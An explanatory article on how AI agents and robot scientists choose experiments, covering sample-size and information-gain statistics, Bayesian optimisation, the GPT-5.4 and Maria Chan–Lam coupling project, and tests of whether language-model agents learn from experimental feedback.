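# How AI Systems Design Experiments, and How Efficient Experiments Go Wrong

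## What does it mean for an AI system to design its own experiments?

In an experiment, someone changes a condition on purpose and measures what follows. Experimental design means deciding which conditions to compare, how often to repeat each one, what to measure and how to analyse the measurements. People used to make nearly all of these decisions, but AI systems now make a growing share of them. They do this in software, where an experiment may be a program that trains another program, and in laboratories where robots handle the liquids. Many of these systems are agents, meaning AI systems, usually language models with tools, that take a series of actions towards a goal.

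A program that chooses its experiments well may need fewer of them, which would save money, materials and time. But every rule for choosing experiments relies on assumptions, for instance that the instrument measures what it seems to measure, or that the score the program maximizes is what people want. If such an assumption is false, an efficient program can reach a wrong answer quickly and cheaply.

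### The experimental loop

Experimental science runs in a loop. An experimenter forms a hypothesis, chooses an experiment to test it, runs the experiment, analyses the results and revises the hypothesis, which then suggests another experiment. Suppose a chemist suspects that an additive raises a reaction's yield (the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum the starting materials could produce). She decides how many vials get the additive and how many don't, runs the reactions, measures the product and compares the two groups. If the additive helps only in some solvents, she has a new hypothesis to test about solvents.

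A person can keep control of any of these steps. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts systems into six levels by how much people intervene. At level 0, people do the science and use AI as a calculating tool. A level 1 system performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. A level 2 system joins several tasks together and may propose experiments, but people repeatedly select and approve what it does. A level 3 system chooses, runs and analyses experiments by itself, but people set the question and the permitted actions. A level 4 system forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, and a level 5 system would find important problems unaided. The scale measures only independence, and King points out that a level 5 system could still produce trivial or incorrect work.

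An AI agent and people can divide the decisions about a single instrument. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that selects and interprets chemical measurements within limits set by people, but needs authorisation for any operation that changes the state of the equipment. In a replay of archived data, the agent measured the highest-yielding condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

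### The statistics of one comparison

Suppose the chemist prepares 24 vials, picks 12 at random for the additive, and finds their mean yield is 9 percentage points higher than the other 12's. Yields vary even among vials with identical contents, so the gap might be due to chance. Say the yields within each group have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the group's mean) of 10 points.

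The null hypothesis is the statement that there is no effect, in this case that the additive does not change the yield. A test tries to reject it. With *n* vials in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), which here is 10 × √(2/12), or about 4.1 points. The observed gap is about 2.2 standard errors. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. Here it is 0.03, meaning that if the additive did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3 times in 100. The p-value is not the probability that the additive is useless.

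Before looking at the data, the chemist should choose a significance threshold, the p-value below which she will reject the null hypothesis. The usual threshold is 0.05. If the additive has no effect and the test's assumptions hold, a test with this threshold will wrongly reject the null hypothesis in 5% of experiments.

Effect size is the size of the difference, here an estimated 9 points. It should be considered separately from the p-value because a very large experiment can give a tiny p-value for a difference too small to matter. Statistical power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size exists. If the additive truly adds 8 points, power is about 50% with 12 vials in each group and about 80% with 25.

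More vials help because they reduce random error, which varies from one measurement to the next and so averages out. Random error can come from a pipette drop that is slightly too small, or from a warm spot on the heating plate if the vials are placed in random order. Systematic error, or bias, shifts measurements in the same direction and does not average out. If the additive absorbs the light that the detector uses to measure the product, and every vial containing it therefore reads 5 points too high, the average for those vials will still be 5 points too high after ten thousand of them.

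Whether anyone discovers the fault depends on the design. The chemist could include a control, a trial whose correct result she knows in advance. For example, a vial with the additive but no product should read zero, so a reading of 5 would expose the fault. If she runs no such vial and measures everything with the one detector, her data will look the same as if the additive worked, and the power calculation will not account for the bias. The bias is then a hidden error, a systematic error that the chosen experiments and their analysis cannot reveal.

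### From Adam to language-model agents

King and colleagues commissioned Adam, a robot that studied baker's yeast, at the end of 2005. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Their paper *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains that Adam combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with gene databases to propose candidate genes. It then chose growth experiments to identify the genes at the lowest total cost, ran them and updated its model. While this loop ran, people only maintained the equipment and restocked supplies, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles, though it worked in a narrow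 domain whose structure people had already written down.

Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery, with less emphasis on explicit hypotheses and more on finding good candidates efficiently. King traces self-driving laboratories to Eve. In these laboratories, software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and automated equipment runs it. Many use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model of past results. A self-driving laboratory can raise a yield without any hypothesis about why it rose. Such laboratories have since made inorganic materials, engineered proteins and tuned catalysts.

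Language-model agents brought back hypotheses, now written in ordinary prose. Coscientist, a 2023 system, searched the internet and technical documentation, wrote code and ran chemistry experiments on automated equipment. Such an agent can read papers and suggest an experiment that nobody had listed in advance. However, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) found in *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* that early language-model agents worked mostly in computation, running simulated experiments rather than physical ones.

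### GPT-5.4 and the Maria laboratory

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project that did run physical experiments. From March to June, OpenAI and the company Molecule.one connected the language model GPT-5.4 to a system called Maria. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes Maria as a set of chemistry models in an agentic framework, together with a robotic laboratory that works with microlitre volumes and the data the laboratory generates.

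The target was Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a nitrogen atom in one molecule to a carbon atom in another. It works poorly when the nitrogen is in a primary sulfonamide, a group common in medicines, partly because the other starting material, a boronic acid, tends to break down before it can react. The finding was that TEMPO, a mild oxidant, improves the reaction.

The division of labour below follows OpenAI's account and an interview that Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, gave to R&D World.

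| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, singled out primary sulfonamides and suggested mild oxidants | Wrote the steering and grading prompts, reviewed the top-ranked proposals, chose four for the laboratory |
| Choice of experiment | GPT-5.4 drafted the comparisons; Maria turned them into grids of reactions | Corrected details and gave the final go-ahead |
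| Execution | Maria ran 10,080 reactions | Helped prepare reagents and consumables |
| Analysis and revision | Maria analysed the raw data; GPT-5.4 reanalysed the results and proposed a second round | Approved the second round |
| Confirmation | None | Repeated reactions by hand for 14 pairs of starting materials and wrote the paper |

On King's scale this is level 2, since the work could not proceed without repeated human selection. OpenAI's own word is "near-autonomous".

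OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited summary of the model's reasoning, describes how GPT-5.4 developed its idea. The model first considered greener solvents, then boric acid as a promoter, and then sulfonamides. Chemists told it to keep the sulfonamides as starting materials and explore other reaction conditions. It considered copper salts, bases, ligands (molecules that bind to the copper) and oxidants, and drafted comparisons that changed only one ingredient. Because the stock solutions would have carried different amounts of solvent into different wells, it added extra solvent to keep the mixture constant. It also added a comparison with twice the copper and no oxidant, to test whether an oxidant was merely making up for too little catalyst.

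TEMPO had a small part in the model's plans. The model called it an "uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter", and the plan at the end of the second of three phases lists six oxidants but not TEMPO. It came back in the third phase, when chemists had asked only for polishing. The model favoured two other mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone. In the laboratory, NMO did about as well as no oxidant, and benzoquinone gave worse results. Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model would probably have passed over TEMPO if fewer experiments had been available. By his account, the breadth of the screen deserves a good part of the credit.

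The experiments also changed between the proposal and the lab. GPT-5.4 had planned 500 pairs of starting materials with mostly 1% copper (relative to the sulfonamide), and a late draft had one molecule of TEMPO for every five of sulfonamide. Maria ran 96 pairs, made from 12 sulfonamides and 8 boronic acids. The first round used 10% to 40% copper and as much TEMPO as sulfonamide. OpenAI attributes the grids to Maria with slight human corrections, the largest of which was to avoid the solvent DMSO. The TEMPO dose mattered, but OpenAI does not specify who chose it or the amount of copper.

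*TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* (Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues) gives the chemistry in full. The first round tested 53 sets of conditions on the 96 pairs, for a total of 5,088 reactions, and led to the choice of TEMPO from ten oxidants. The second tested 52 sets, or 4,992 reactions. The best set of conditions used two molecules of TEMPO per molecule of sulfonamide and 20% copper, and gave a mean yield of 25.2%, against 16.6% with the same copper and no oxidant. The share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Yield generally increased with the dose of TEMPO, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance on one plate.

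When chemists repeated the experiment by hand, adding TEMPO increased the measured product for 11 of 14 pairs and more than doubled it for 8 of them. The repeat consisted of two tests. In the first, the chemists used four pairs that had already done fairly well with TEMPO, a choice that favoured TEMPO, but they gave the TEMPO-free vials four times as much copper. Three of the four pairs gave more product with TEMPO. The second test is more telling because it used the same amount of copper with and without TEMPO, and nine of its ten pairs included boronic acids new to the project. TEMPO increased the product for eight of the ten pairs and cut it to about a quarter for one of the other two.

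### Inference, objective and conduct

King writes that "every arrow in this loop is a potential failure point". The failures fall into three kinds, and guarding against one kind does little to prevent the others.

An experimenter can draw the wrong inference from the data. Maria's yields are estimated from light absorption and corrected by a calculation of how strongly each product should absorb. The paper's supporting information omits the estimation method as confidential, and Byrski told R&D World that there was no plan to release the raw reaction data. An error in the calculated absorption would raise or lower both yields in a comparison alike, so TEMPO's advantage could survive it, but interference from TEMPO itself would affect only one side. The team reanalysed the key reactions with a slower chemical separation and reached the same conclusions. For four of the pairs repeated by hand,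 the chemists also measured yield by nuclear magnetic resonance, which does not rely on light absorption. The yield rose in three pairs (from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99%) and fell in one, from 49% to 42%. These results make it unlikely that an error in the absorption-based estimates explains the whole effect.

An AI system can draw sound inferences from its experiments and still pursue the wrong objective. In its early plans, GPT-5.4 aimed for a process with no more than 1% or 2% copper, which would suit manufacturing. But the laboratory scored conditions by yield, and the highest-scoring conditions need 20% copper and a large dose of TEMPO. Rzymkowski and colleagues report that TEMPO still helps at lower copper loadings, so the original aim could still be pursued. If the score had penalized copper use, however, a different recipe from the same 10,080 reactions might have ranked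 first.

An experiment can also go wrong in the lab, through a wrong ingredient, a blocked pipette or a dangerous mixture. The written record can be inconsistent too. For the ten-pair test, the paper gives two equivalents of TEMPO, but the procedure in the supporting information lists one. UA.News reports in *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* that in a later project combining Maria with Google's Gemini 4, nearly all of the first 384 experiments contained two ingredients that neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed were incompatible.

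## How does an agent decide which experiment to run next?

The simplest way to plan an experiment is to fix all of it in advance. The chemist with the additive already knows which two groups of vials she will compare, so her main decision is how many vials to put in each. An agent with a long list of possible experiments also has to choose which one to run, and it can use the result to choose the next one.

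The usual approach is to define a score for how well an experiment would serve its purpose, calculate it for each candidate and run the candidate with the best score. The calculation needs a statistical model because the agent has to predict what each experiment might show before running it (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, *Optimal experimental design*, 2024).

### Choosing a sample size in advance

In the early twentieth century, statisticians working on farm trials judged a design by how sensitive it made a hypothesis test. A sample-size calculation follows the same idea by finding the smallest experiment that reaches a chosen power, usually 80% with a significance threshold of 0.05.

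As before, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/*n*). The test rejects the null hypothesis when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true difference, δ, and in 80% of experiments it is higher than the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. The test therefore has 80% power when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives the number of vials per group:

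*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

For an additive that raises the yield by 8 points, with a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives 24.5, which is why the chemist needed about 25 vials in each group. An effect of half a standard deviation needs about 63 per group. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation needs about 1,568, because *n* depends on the square of the effect: an effect one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many vials. (The formula is an approximation, and small experiments need slightly more.)

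The chemist has to supply σ and δ herself. She can estimate σ from earlier reactions, and δ is the smallest improvement she would be sorry to miss. The formula then gives the size of a comparison she has already chosen, but it doesn't help her choose between testing the additive and testing a new solvent.

### Expected information gain

An agent can rank experiments by how much it expects each one to reduce its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Entropy measures that uncertainty. If hypothesis *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. For two equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero if one is certain.

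The expected information gain of an experiment *d* is

EIG(*d*) = *H* − Σ *P*(*y* | *d*) *H*(*y*)

The sum runs over the possible results *y*. *P*(*y* | *d*) is the probability of each result, and *H*(*y*) is the entropy that would remain after it. The expected information gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment. The agent averages because it does not yet know which result it will get. *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (2015) equivalently defines the gain as the average distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the probabilities before and after the data. The statistician Dennis Lindley developed this approach in 1956, but Huan and colleagues note that the calculations were mostly impractical until computers and algorithms improved.

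Suppose that hypotheses A and B are equally likely, and that a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. A positive result raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, and a negative result does the same for B. Either result reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If the probabilities of a positive result are instead 0.6 and 0.4, either result raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis to only 0.6. That leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.03 bits, about one-eighteenth of the gain from the first test.

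A result can be unpredictable without being informative. If a test comes out positive half the time whether hypothesis A or hypothesis B is true, nobody can predict the result better than chance, but the test's expected information gain is zero.

The calculation is easier when each hypothesis predicts one definite result, because the agent only has to count how many hypotheses predict each result. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes how Ideker and colleagues used this count to choose experiments on gene networks. With eight equally likely networks, an experiment that splits them four against four gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them seven against one gives 0.54 bits on average. If all eight predict different results, the experiment gives 3 bits and identifies the right network.

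Picking the most informative next experiment does not guarantee the shortest series of experiments. Atias and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, instead picked the experiment for which the predictions of two of the best-fitting networks differed most. This rule did better than the entropy score in tests on two models of signalling in human cells. An agent can also plan several experiments ahead and choose the one that starts the best sequence, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly the further ahead it plans.

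### Costs and the 2004 robot scientist

Expected information gain does not include the price of a test. If the test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 costs $500 and the test with 0.6 and 0.4 costs $10, the cheaper test yields about 2.9 bits per $1,000 and the more expensive one about 1.1. Ranking by bits per dollar therefore puts the cheaper test first.

That ranking can mislead because repeats of a weak test partly duplicate each other. The agent needs 28 runs of the cheap test, rather than 18, to expect the same 0.53 bits. At $10 each, the 28 runs cost $280, still less than the single expensive test. At $20 each, the cheap test still ranks higher, with 1.5 bits per $1,000 against 1.1, but the 28 runs cost $560, more than the expensive test.

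King and colleagues gave their robot scientist a rule that takes later costs into account. It aims for the lowest expected total cost of eliminating every hypothesis but one. If *M* is the set of surviving hypotheses, the expected cost is

EC(*M*) = min over *e* of [*Cₑ* + *pₑ* EC(*M*⁺) + (1 − *pₑ*) EC(*M*⁻)]

*Cₑ* is the cost of experiment *e*, and *pₑ* is the probability that its result is positive. *M*⁺ and *M*⁻ are the hypotheses that would survive a positive and a negative result. The expected cost is zero once only one hypothesis is left. The robot approximated the expected cost, because an exact calculation would have to follow every possible sequence of experiments and results. It multiplied the average cost of the other experiments by an estimate of how many more it would need, then added the cost of *e*. It based the estimate on the entropy of the surviving hypotheses, since each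 yes-or-no result can supply at most 1 bit of information.

The team published a test of this rule in *Nature* in 2004, before it built Adam. Its earlier robot had to rediscover what eight yeast genes do in a pathway that biologists already understood. In each experiment, the robot took yeast that lacked one of the genes, added one or two of nine metabolites (small molecules that the pathway makes or uses) and checked whether the yeast grew. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* counts 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. The team allowed five rounds, or about 10 days. It compared the cost-aware rule with always running the cheapest available experiment and with choosing at random.

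Muggleton and Zauner report in *Towards 2020 Science* that the cost-aware rule cut costs threefold compared with cheapest-first selection and a hundredfold compared with random selection. The hundredfold figure depends heavily on one metabolite with a relative cost of 9,375, while the other eight ranged from 10 to 633. One in five of the possible experiments included the expensive one. If a pair costs the sum of its two metabolites, this metabolite raises the average cost of a random experiment from about 270 to about 2,100. The threefold saving is better evidence for the rule, because cheapest-first selection also avoids the expensive metabolite.

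The robot did about as well as graduate students on the same task. Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work* reported that the robot also spent less because it ran fewer experiments, but the review of active learning describes the costs and number of trials as comparable.

A good selection rule cannot make up for a poor set of experiments. For five of the eight genes, no combination of the available metabolites could narrow the answer to one enzyme, so the target answer was a set of two to four enzymes. The task was also a rediscovery, so the team could check that the correct answers were among the hypotheses. Adam later used the same approximation on open questions, testing 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes whose genes were unknown. Its experiments confirmed 12 hypotheses for which the team knew of no previous evidence. A literature survey found strong existing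 evidence for six of the hypotheses.

### Bayesian optimisation

Many laboratories want a better recipe and have no list of hypotheses to choose between. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best conditions by repeating three steps.

The software first fits a statistical model to the results so far. This surrogate model stands in for the real experiment by predicting the result of each untried condition and estimating how uncertain that prediction is. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which usually assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so its predictions become less certain farther from the conditions the laboratory has tried.

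An acquisition function then gives each untried condition a score that combines the prediction with the uncertainty. One widely used function is expected improvement:

EI(*x*) = E[max(0, *y*(*x*) − *y*₀)]

Here *y*(*x*) is the uncertain result at condition *x*, and *y*₀ is the best result so far. A result below *y*₀ counts as zero, since the laboratory can always keep its old recipe.

Finally, the equipment runs the condition with the highest score, and the software adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the scores are too small to justify another experiment.

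Suppose the best yield so far is 41%. The surrogate predicts 40% at 65 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 35% at 90 °C, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected improvement is about 0.4 points at 65 °C and 1.7 points at 90 °C. The software runs the reaction at 90 °C, despite the lower predicted yield, because the greater uncertainty there makes a large improvement more likely. Testing uncertain conditions is called exploration, and staying close to the best known conditions is called exploitation.

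The choice of acquisition function affects the balance. Another common function adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction. With a multiple of 1, the scores are 42 at 65 °C and 45 at 90 °C, so the agent runs the hotter reaction next. With a multiple of 0.5, they are 41 and 40, so it runs the cooler one. People can also exclude conditions from the search, for example because the mixture would overflow the vial or be dangerous to heat.

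### Finding the best condition and testing a hypothesis

Bayesian optimisation and expected information gain often select different experiments. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the substrate (the molecule the enzyme acts on), or it may attach to another part of the enzyme. A large amount of substrate can crowd the drug out only if the two compete.

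The table applies the standard equations for these two mechanisms to an enzyme with a maximum rate of 100. At the dose used, the drug halves the rate if it attaches elsewhere.

| Mixture | Rate if the drug competes | Rate if it attaches elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Little substrate, with the drug | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Much substrate, with the drug | 98 | 50 |
| Much substrate, no drug | 99 | 99 |

A search for the fastest reaction ends up at the mixture with no drug. Both hypotheses about the drug's mechanism predict the same rate there, so the measurement can't help distinguish them. A test of the mechanism combines the drug with a lot of substrate, because the predictions are far apart under those conditions. With little substrate, the predictions are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference.

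GPT-5.4's comparison with twice the copper and no oxidant was this sort of test, because it could rule out an explanation whatever the yield was.

An optimiser can also succeed without learning the general rule behind its success. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that used Bayesian optimisation to find mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. Three of the ten possible ingredients were dyes, and all three reduced the output. The search stopped adding them after a few batches, but it did not group them as dyes. It had linked each one separately with a lower yield, and would have done the same with 100 dyes. A chemist who wanted to know why dyes reduce the output would have had to keep testing them, and those trials would not have helped find the mixture that produces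 the most hydrogen.

### Language models that propose and statistics that choose

A language model's training text includes material about dyes, so it can supply this kind of background knowledge. Cissé and colleagues combined the two methods in a system called BORA. Most of the time, BORA can run ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When progress stalls and the surrogate is very uncertain, a language model reviews the results, forms hypotheses and suggests new trials based on them. In an intermediate mode, the optimiser generates candidate trials and the language model picks among them.

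In a simulated version of the hydrogen experiment, ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached an average of 11.6 micromoles per hour after 150 trials, while BORA with OpenAI's o3 model reached 25.3, out of a possible 28.4. BORA gained much of its advantage early, when the language model was using chemical reasoning to propose mixtures and the ordinary optimiser was still sampling at random. In some runs, however, the language model found the group's earlier paper on this reaction and took general rules from it, such as avoiding dyes. In some settings, language models alone matched or beat BORA's combination of language model and optimiser.

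BORA's language model proposes trials. In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), the language model instead proposes explanations, written as equations, and a statistical routine chooses the trials. One test used ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The agent can set seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances, and has to find an equation that predicts the reaction rate.

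1. The agent starts with three measurements and a pool of candidate equations. Nine are standard, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposes up to 12 more.
2. A numerical routine fits the constants in each equation to the data and gives the equation a weight. The weight rises with the quality of the fit and falls with the number of constants, since an equation with more constants can fit almost anything.
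3. A search routine looks for the settings at which the weighted equations disagree most about the rate, and the agent takes a measurement there.
4. The numerical routine refits the equations. If the best one still fits poorly, the language model sees the data and proposes six more. The routine fits and weights these too, and drops the weakest so that the pool never exceeds 24.
5. The agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has chosen 22 experiments.

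The weights in step 2 come from the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For an equation with *k* constants that fits *n* measurements with a maximum likelihood *L*, the weight is proportional to *L*/*n*^(*k*/2). With 25 measurements, each extra constant divides the weight by 5, so a constant is worth including only if it makes the data at least 5 times as likely.

The disagreement in step 3 approximates expected information gain and is quicker to calculate. Its simplest form is the weighted variance of the predictions. If the two explanations of the drug have equal weight, the variance is about 590 for the mixture with a lot of substrate and the drug, 0.01 for the mixture with little substrate, and zero for the mixture without the drug. The routine would choose the mixture with the highest variance without using any knowledge of enzymes.

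Murphy found that, after the same number of experiments, the agent predicted the rates of new reactions more accurately than three other methods. One was LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an automated search for equations. In the other two, a language model predicted the rates directly. One of those two received the same measurements the agent chose, so better experiments alone cannot explain the agent's greater accuracy. The comparison covers 115 of the 171 attempted runs, because LLM-AutoSciLab could not be scored at every stage in the others.

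One run shows why the agent needs new proposals. Its equations fitted poorly after 6 experiments and again after 15, and both times the language model added more equations. The second batch included one that sharply reduced the error. But the method does not always find the right equation. For a reaction that follows a simple power law, the agent had settled on a different formula after 15 experiments, with an error of 0.115. LLM-AutoSciLab's error was 0.018, and the passing threshold was 0.05.

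The same loop works with more complicated models. In a second test, the agent studied 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. For each patient, it saw two six-hour records and then chose four more experiments from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. The candidate models were systems of differential equations with hidden quantities, such as insulin that the body has not yet absorbed. Again, the agent predicted patients' responses to new meals and doses better than its rivals.

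The weights can overstate the support for an equation. They add up to 1 across the equations in the pool, leaving no probability for equations that nobody has proposed, so an equation can have a weight close to 1 merely because its competitors are worse. In some versions, the weight also depends on the range of values that the language model allows for each constant. If the language model sets a narrow range around the best fit after seeing the data, the equation appears better supported than it is. Murphy therefore treats the weights as a tool for prediction and does not claim that they are accurate probabilities that a mechanism is true.

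Yuh and colleagues built a similar system with a fuller measure of information. A measurement can help to choose between equations, and it can also pin down the constants within an equation. Their system adds the two:

total gain = gain about the equation + gain about its constants, given the equation

If a rule scores experiments only by how much they would reveal about which equation is correct, it gives little guidance once one equation is much better supported than the others, even if that equation's constants are still uncertain. On the two benchmarks where Yuh and colleagues compared selection methods, a measure combining information about the equation and its constants gave a lower final error than either part alone or random selection. On one of the two, the other methods' final error was nearly as low.

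They also tested whether the language model, Claude Opus 5.5, could do the fitting and weighting itself instead of leaving them to numerical routines. Each run had 20 randomly chosen measurements and 12 candidate equations, which always included the correct one.

| Who chooses the equation | Who fits the constants | Prediction error (direct prediction = 1) | Correct equation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
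| Nobody: the language model predicts directly | Nobody | 1.00 | Not applicable |
| Language model | Language model | 0.61 | 79.3% |
| Language model | Numerical routine | 0.37 | 79.3% |
| Numerical routine | Numerical routine | 0.21 | 84.8% |

The case for using a numerical routine is clearer for fitting than for choosing. The language model identified the correct equation more often than the routine did on two of the four benchmarks (98.9% against 96.7% for enzyme reactions, and 90.0% against 78.6% for altered physical laws), but much less often on the other two (18.5% against 63.0%, and 50.0% against 83.3%). The routine still had lower prediction error overall.

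### What all of these rules assume

Every method here, from the sample-size formula to the Model Discovery Agent, assumes that the hypotheses under consideration include a good one, that the noise model is right, and that the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure.

If no good hypothesis is on the list, the agent will choose the experiments that best separate the bad ones. In the example with hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the two even if both are false. Yuh and colleagues point out that further measurements cannot by themselves add a missing equation, so both they and Murphy go back to the language model for new ones. That helps only if the language model proposes a good one. Similarly, in Bayesian optimisation, the search can miss a narrow peak between two temperatures it has tried if the surrogate assumes that yield changes smoothly with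 temperature. A wrong model can also distort the choice of experiments.

The noise model determines how much an experiment seems to be worth. If the chemist assumes that her yields have a standard deviation of 10 points and it is actually 15, her 25 vials per group give her a power of a little under 50% instead of 80%. The form of the noise matters too. Murphy tested his agent on simulated nerve cells in which the channels that carry current open and close at random. For one type of cell, the agent's prediction error was 0.38 when its model included this randomness and 7.41 when its model treated the cell as deterministic, with noise only in the measurements. The two versions used the same candidate mechanisms and the same experiments, but they fitted the constants differently. Across all six types of cell, the models with random channels did much better under either fitting method.

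Two of the benchmarks used by Yuh and colleagues also conflict with an assumption of the fitting routine. The routine treats repeated measurements as independent evidence, but on these benchmarks, repeating a measurement at the same settings returns exactly the same number, including the noise. A repeat would therefore lower the routine's estimate of uncertainty without adding any information.

None of the formulas has a term for a faulty instrument. If an agent relies on the test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the detector is stuck on positive, each reading multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9. After five readings the odds are 59,049 to 1, whichever hypothesis is true. The simulated tests of the Model Discovery Agent and its relatives cannot show how often such faults occur, because a simulator returns the quantity the agent asked for, with at most some noise added. A laboratory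 detector may respond to something else, as the chemist's did when her additive absorbed light.

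## How well do language-model agents choose experiments?

An agent can choose good experiments by using background knowledge from its training text about which ones are likely to work, or by learning from results as they come in. Learning matters most on new problems, where the training text helps little. Comparing an agent with random choice can't show whether it learns, because an agent that ignored every result might still beat random choice by using background knowledge.

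### The shuffled-label test

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether agents learn from experimental results by giving them false ones. It used BioDiscoveryAgent, a program that prompts a language model to pick genes for an experiment, shows it the results and prompts it to pick more. The results came from five archived datasets, each covering more than 18,000 genes. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds, trying to find "hits", genes whose disruption strongly changed something in the cell, such as the production of an immune signal.

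In the control version, the program gave each gene a result that belonged to another gene. If 12 of the 128 genes were hits, the agent still saw 12 hits, but at random places in the list. This shuffling broke the link between each gene and its own result without changing the prompt's length, format or overall mix of results. It should therefore hurt an agent that learns from results but make little difference to one that relies on background knowledge.

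Shuffling the results made almost no difference. Averaged over the five datasets, the agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, found 53 hits with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. The figures were 37 and 39 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 28 and 30 for Qwen-2-7B. Choosing at random found about 30, so Claude's lead over random choice seems to have come from its prior knowledge.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the agents failed to learn because the data held nothing to learn, by running classical methods on the same datasets. One of them, linear UCB, fits a linear model to numerical descriptions of the genes, then picks genes by predicted result plus a bonus for uncertainty. Using descriptions taken from the two small language models, it beat the agents in eight of ten comparisons. A Gaussian process was less consistent. It found 148 hits on one dataset, where the agents found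 39 and 33, but it lost to the Llama agent on three of the other four. In a separate comparison, linear UCB averaged 84 hits, against 59 for an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, with a tool for finding similar genes.

The models' background knowledge was still useful. In a hybrid method, the language model named five genes per round and a program tested their nearest untested neighbours. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one version averaged 91 hits, compared with 48 when random genes replaced the ones Claude named.

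The shuffling test had only five runs per condition and included one proprietary model. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to open-source models.

### Eight hundred gene-knockout campaigns

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test with newer models. Their data came from microscope images of cells in which biologists had knocked out one of about 8,000 genes. Software had turned the images into measurements, such as the brightness of a stain in the nucleus. In each campaign, the agent chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds, looking for knockouts that changed one particular measurement. The team ran 800 campaigns, testing each of eight methods ten times on each of ten measurements.

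| Method | Language model | Mean hits per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process using known protein interactions | None | 19.5 |
| Agent without results | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Agent with true results | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 |
| Agent without results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Agent with shuffled results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Agent with true results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3 |
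| Agent with true results, further measurements and a list of hypotheses | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.4 |

Sonnet 4.6 found 44% more hits when it was given true results than when it was given none. It also did better with true results than with shuffled ones on all ten measurements. If the link between gene and result made no difference, the same kind of results would win all ten comparisons only about 2 times in 1,024.

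Including an agent without results improves the shuffling test, because false results can mislead an agent that does learn. On four of the ten measurements, the agent did significantly worse with shuffled results than with none, because it used its experiments to test relatives of false hits. The 10.9-hit gap between true and shuffled results therefore overstates the agent's gain from feedback, which was 8.9 hits.

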